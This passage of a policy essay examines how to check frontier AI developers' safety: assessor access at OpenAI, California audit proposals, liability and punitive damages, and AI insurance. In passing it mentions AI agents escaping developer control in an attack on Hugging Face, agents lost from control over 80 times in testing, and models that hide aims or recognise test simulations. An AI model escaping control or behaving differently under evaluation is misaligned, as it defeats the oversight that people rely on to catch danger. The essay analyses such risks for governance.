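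Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its main protection is disclosure. It will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, and it will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. This should let readers tell when the evidence is limited, but it won't give Transluce the evidence it lacked.

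Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. thezvi quotes Apollo explaining that OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can tell its readers so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, thinks the restrictions on talking to staff are a serious weakness, because employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve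 OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which might well deter employees from reporting something damaging.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it argued that the access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI has good reasons for some of the limits. An outsider with complete access could leak trade secrets or details of a security weakness, and some assessors also work with its competitors. But the risk of leaks is a better reason to vet assessors and redact secrets than to ban publishing any result about an internal model.

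The California acts might not change these terms much. SB 813's test is whether an IVO is free of the developer's control in reaching its conclusions, and all the assessors could argue that they are. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe gaps in their access, which Transluce already plans to do, but doesn't entitle them to any access. Goodfire might face a real constraint, because it couldn't conduct a covered audit of controls it had helped OpenAI design for a training run.

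### The November recommendations

Hadfield was one of the four expert advisers on the report Newsom ordered, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends a much stronger system. The state would set minimum safety standards for developers instead of leaving them to write their own, and it would require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. In an emergency, officials could order a developer to shut down a model.

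Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that developers would have to give IVOs sufficient access and that regulators would receive the IVOs' findings unredacted. Developers therefore couldn't hide unfavourable findings from the state, though they could still protect their secrets from the public.

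The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked technical expertise. If a licence is worth $5 million in future profits and a cursory audit saves $150,000, the cursory audit is unprofitable when it carries more than a 3% chance of losing the licence. But if only a handful of organisations are qualified to audit the largest developers, officials may hesitate to revoke a licence, and the auditors will know that.

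The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, so that developers no longer choose their own. If the state picked one of six auditors at random each year, a critical auditor would have the same one-in-six chance of returning as a lenient one. Assignment worked in Gujarat together with central payment and back-checks, and California would probably need those too. Even an assigned auditor may want to stay on good terms with a developer to get research access or jobs for its staff later.

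Anthropic's head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation but did not commit the company to its details. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and the shutdown power. The recommendations have no force until legislators adopt them, and legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December 2026. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex (2026), had already described the September acts as a first step towards compulsory audits.

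### Compulsory audits and voluntary promises

Illinois has already taken that step with SB 315, which makes annual audits compulsory from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the state's legislation with laws in California and New York on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Compulsory audits prevent developers who expect a bad result from opting out. If five of ten developers had serious faults and only the other five volunteered, even perfect audits would find none of those faults.

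Requiring assessments by law can also make developers less cooperative. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations assessed only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum, which may make it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan is more worried that companies will stage tests to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. Both could be right, because a law can force a developer to open its records but can't easily make its engineers volunteer information that isn't in them.

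The federal government has relied on promises instead. In September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence". OpenAI has cited its agreement with the four assessors as a way of meeting its commitments, which it describes as independent assessments of its safety controls. Such assessments are closer to auditing procedures than to measuring whether a model is safe. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so if OpenAI decides that six weeks of restricted access is enough, no court can require it to offer more.

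## Liability and insurance as a price on unmeasured risk

A company can lose a lawsuit over harm it causes even if its safety promises are unenforceable. If a developer has to pay for whatever harm its models do, it has a reason to be careful even when no regulator can tell how careful it is. The state has to measure only the harm, after it happens. For example, a developer with a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm would pay an average of $5 million a year in damages. It will buy any safeguard that reduces that average by more than the safeguard costs.

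This approach is simplest under strict liability, where the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under the more common rule of negligence, the developer pays only if it was careless, so a court has to judge how careful it was. In doing so, the court may consider an audit under California's SB 813.

### When the firm can't pay

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability has the advantage over regulation when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and when holding trials for the few harms that occur costs less than inspecting everyone. Liability does worse when victims may never sue, or when the company can't pay for all the harm.

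AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. But a victim may not be able to show which model caused a harm, or may notice it only years later. Damages for the largest harms could also exceed what any company owns, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk for $300 million a year would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected loss by only $50 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

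Some developers are worth much more than $100 billion. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic's planned share offering. Owners with that much to lose would have a strong reason to avoid a $1 trillion catastrophe. Victims couldn't count on full compensation, though, because much of the company's value is expected future profit, which could vanish after the accident. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion, or 13% of the $1 trillion in damage. And no payment can compensate the dead, so the Common Dreams article calls for the state to license developers and test models before release.

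### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. This would make developers pay for catastrophic risk while they are still able to.

In the example above, the firm pays nothing for $900 million of the expected yearly harm. Suppose the same carelessness also causes a lesser accident about once every ten years. If courts added $9 billion to the damages for each of those accidents, the firm would pay an extra $900 million a year on average, which equals the harm it would otherwise not pay for.

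But to set that figure, a court has to know the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If that probability were 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the right addition would be $90 million, and the parties could probably find expert witnesses to support either number. The court would face the measurement problem that liability was supposed to avoid.

American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will be constitutional. If the lesser accident did $20 million of damage, $9 billion in punitive damages would be 450 times the compensation.

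Weil's rule also can't price a danger that comes without warning, such as a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage. And because the rule would use small accidents as another proxy for the larger risk, a developer could reduce its payments by preventing or concealing those accidents without reducing that risk.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face resembles the incidents Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but showed that AI agents could escape their developer's control. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes the attorney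 general's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

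The case will test whether courts can make a developer pay for taking risks, but the payments California wants aren't based on the size of the risk. The state is asking for the profits from the alleged misconduct, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. But the court could count violations differently, and the order or the loss of profits could cost far more.

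PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's June 2026 suit claims strict liability as well as negligence. The strict liability claim would make the suit a better test of liability without a judgement of the company's care, but the state is also asking the court for that judgement by arguing that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

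The count of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. Other developers may decide it is safer not to look for such incidents, unless the law punishes them for not looking.

### Which company should pay

Many people use a developer's model through another company's product, so lawmakers also have to decide which company should be responsible for its safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Only the agencies pay for accidents, but the developer still gains something from safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

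The developer may still do too little. Suppose extra safety training would cost it $7 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. If the developer could recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it would get $5 million and so would skip the training, even though the industry would have gained $3 million overall. Competing agencies, by contrast, generally do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

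Larger fines for accidents increase safety in Tsoy's model, and so do minimum standards if they are strict enough to have any effect. Standards that are too strict can drive the developer out of the market or lead agencies to stop using AI. These results assume that the firms are alike, that AI gives none of them a decisive advantage, and that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. The model also leaves out catastrophes.

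Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a minimum standard can make a product less safe. A developer builds a general model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. In a simple version of their example, the product's revenue equals its safety level, the two firms share the revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

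| Minimum safety standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the developer knows the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway, so it leaves all the work to the specialist. The product is slightly less safe than without a standard. In the third row, each firm has to do its share. Safety doubles and both firms earn more, because neither can leave the work to the other.

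Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the specialist will backfire whenever the firms share revenue and their costs follow this pattern. But a standard at or above the level the firms would reach on their own can't backfire. They also assume that safer products earn more and that the regulator can measure safety and punish any breach.

Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. When the firms negotiate may matter too. In Tsoy's model, the agencies negotiate fees after the developer has done its safety work, so a developer that leaves the work to its customers can charge them less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on the split beforehand. A regulator planning to regulate only the specialist would therefore need to know how firms in that industry negotiate.

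### How a premium prices risk

Whichever company is liable can pay an insurer a regular premium to take on part of the risk. Suppose a developer's policy pays up to $50 million, and the insurer estimates a 2% chance of a full claim each year. The expected claim is $1 million a year, so the insurer charges that plus its costs and a profit. If a safeguard halves the risk and the insurer lowers the premium to match, the developer saves $500,000 a year.

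The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect its customers. If it charged $1 million to both a developer with a 1% risk and one with a 3% risk, the careful developer would overpay by $500,000 and might leave. The insurer would then lose an average of $500,000 a year on the careless one. Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, so insurers often require precautions.

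California's verifiers lose no money directly if a model they approved does harm, but an insurer that covered the model would. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this makes insurers better judges of risk. It proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, as nearly every American state requires of car owners.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To certify a product, assessors review the applicant's controls and test the agent, for example by trying to make it leak customer data or invent facts. Underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price, often use simulations to estimate how frequently a system makes mistakes. *AI runs into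 its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, calls this a de facto audit of the technology.

These tests suit ordinary errors, which are common enough to count. They are much less informative about a model that can recognise a simulation. Claims records won't help with catastrophes either. By the rule of three, an insurer would need records covering about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that a developer's yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000.

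The policy limit also reduces the insurer's incentive to prevent catastrophes. With a $50 million limit, the insurer pays the same amount whether the harm is $50 million or $1 trillion. If ordinary accidents lead to a full claim in 2% of years and a catastrophe does in 0.1%, ordinary accidents cost the insurer $1 million a year on average and catastrophes cost it $50,000. It would therefore pay up to twenty times as much to prevent the ordinary accidents. A developer might earn a low premium by preventing ordinary accidents, such as billing mistakes, while doing little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

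### Have insurers made other industries safer?

Supporters of AI insurance cite insurers' record of improving fire and car safety. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe how a Philadelphia fire insurer founded in 1752 encouraged people to build with brick. Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested electrical products, and in 1959 they founded an institute that later rated how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout and colleagues say the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, though the institute can't account for any of the fall before it was founded.

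Legal scholars disagree about how typical these successes are. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can often control risk better than governments, because they have detailed claims data and can charge less to customers who take precautions. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, 2022) replies that insurers often have little ability or incentive to make their customers safer. An insurer can instead charge more for a risky customer or refuse to cover the risk. If it pays for research into prevention, its competitors benefit too.

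The disagreement matters for AI because the best examples involve precautions that insurers could easily check. An inspector can see whether a house is brick, and engineers can measure what a crash does to a test dummy. Insurers can also check whether a company limits what its AI agents can access, and a discount for doing so might prevent many losses. But they have no comparable way to check a model for hidden aims, so a discount for having none would instead reward companies for passing whatever test the insurer used.

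### The market in late 2026

So far insurers have offered developers little cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy that covers up to $50 million in losses from errors by AI models. CalMatters notes that California law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths, so the policy would pay at most 5% of a $1 billion loss.

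The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 report that OpenAI had found only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of coverage if anyone sold it.

Insurers are also limiting what they cover for businesses that use AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. An insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told regulators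 it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. The insurance broker Marsh has called them a backward step and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

Even specialised AI insurance policies may not cover the risks that worry buyers most. Bloomberg Law found that some exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That exclusion could apply to almost any large language model.

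Insurers are particularly worried that many customers will suffer losses at once because they use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and it will get more than twenty in fewer than one year in 500. If the companies all rely on one model and a fault in it would make them all claim together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year either way, but the insurer needs access to $1 billion if the companies would all claim together. An executive at the broker Aon, quoted by AI Central, said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but described a failure that spread through a shared model as "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

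Anthropic similarly warns investors in its share prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company has an interest in disclosing every conceivable risk, because investors could sue it over one it left out, but its warning is consistent with what insurers say. Anthropic also discloses in the prospectus that insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

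Insurance could still affect executives personally. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could use problems reported under September's voluntary accord to deny executives cover against lawsuits. That would give executives a reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage people from reporting them.

### Sharing the largest losses

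Several proposals are meant to create the cover that the market lacks. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) proposes four government interventions to build a robust AI insurance market, mainly to speed up the adoption of AI. Cheaper cover could speed up adoption without making any model safer if insurers paid claims but didn't adjust premiums to the risk.

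*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance for the most extreme losses. Government money could compensate more victims, but developers would again lack a financial reason to reduce extreme risks unless they paid for the coverage according to their risk. If taxpayers cover everything above $100 billion for a flat fee, a developer gains nothing by limiting the damage from an accident to $100 billion instead of $1 trillion.

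One precedent Stetler draws on is the nuclear industry, where American law makes all operators contribute if one has a major accident. In an essay on AI liability, Reddy writes that this gave each operator a stake in the others' safety. The operators created an institute to oversee safety at one another's plants, partly because another company's negligence could cost them money. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make AI developers share liability similarly. The plan would increase the money available to victims, and it could make developers less eager to race each other, since each would help pay for its rivals' accidents.

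*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, September 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for the companies that build the most advanced models. The developers would own the insurer, so their own money would pay the claims. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Its experts could investigate what went wrong, whereas most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers negotiate.

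All three authors have experience relevant to the proposal, but they also have a financial interest in it through their ties to AIUC, which could benefit if developers bought more insurance. Kvist, formerly of Anthropic, and Dattani, formerly of METR, founded the company, and Trout is a research fellow there.

Suppose five developers, each able to pay $100 billion, agree to share the cost of any catastrophe. Victims of a $1 trillion accident could then recover $500 billion instead of $100 billion. But the agreement wouldn't give a developer any more reason to reduce its own 1 in 1,000 annual risk of causing such an accident. Eliminating that risk would still save it an average of only $100 million a year, because it could never lose more than $100 billion. The other four would save an average of $400 million a year between them, so they would have a reason to inspect that developer and insist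 on safeguards.

A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would reduce risk only if its members were willing to confront each other and knew what to look for. They might prefer to overlook each other's faults, or refuse to show a competitor how their newest model works. Their engineers would probably be better inspectors than an ordinary insurer's, but they too could miss a flaw that no current test can detect.
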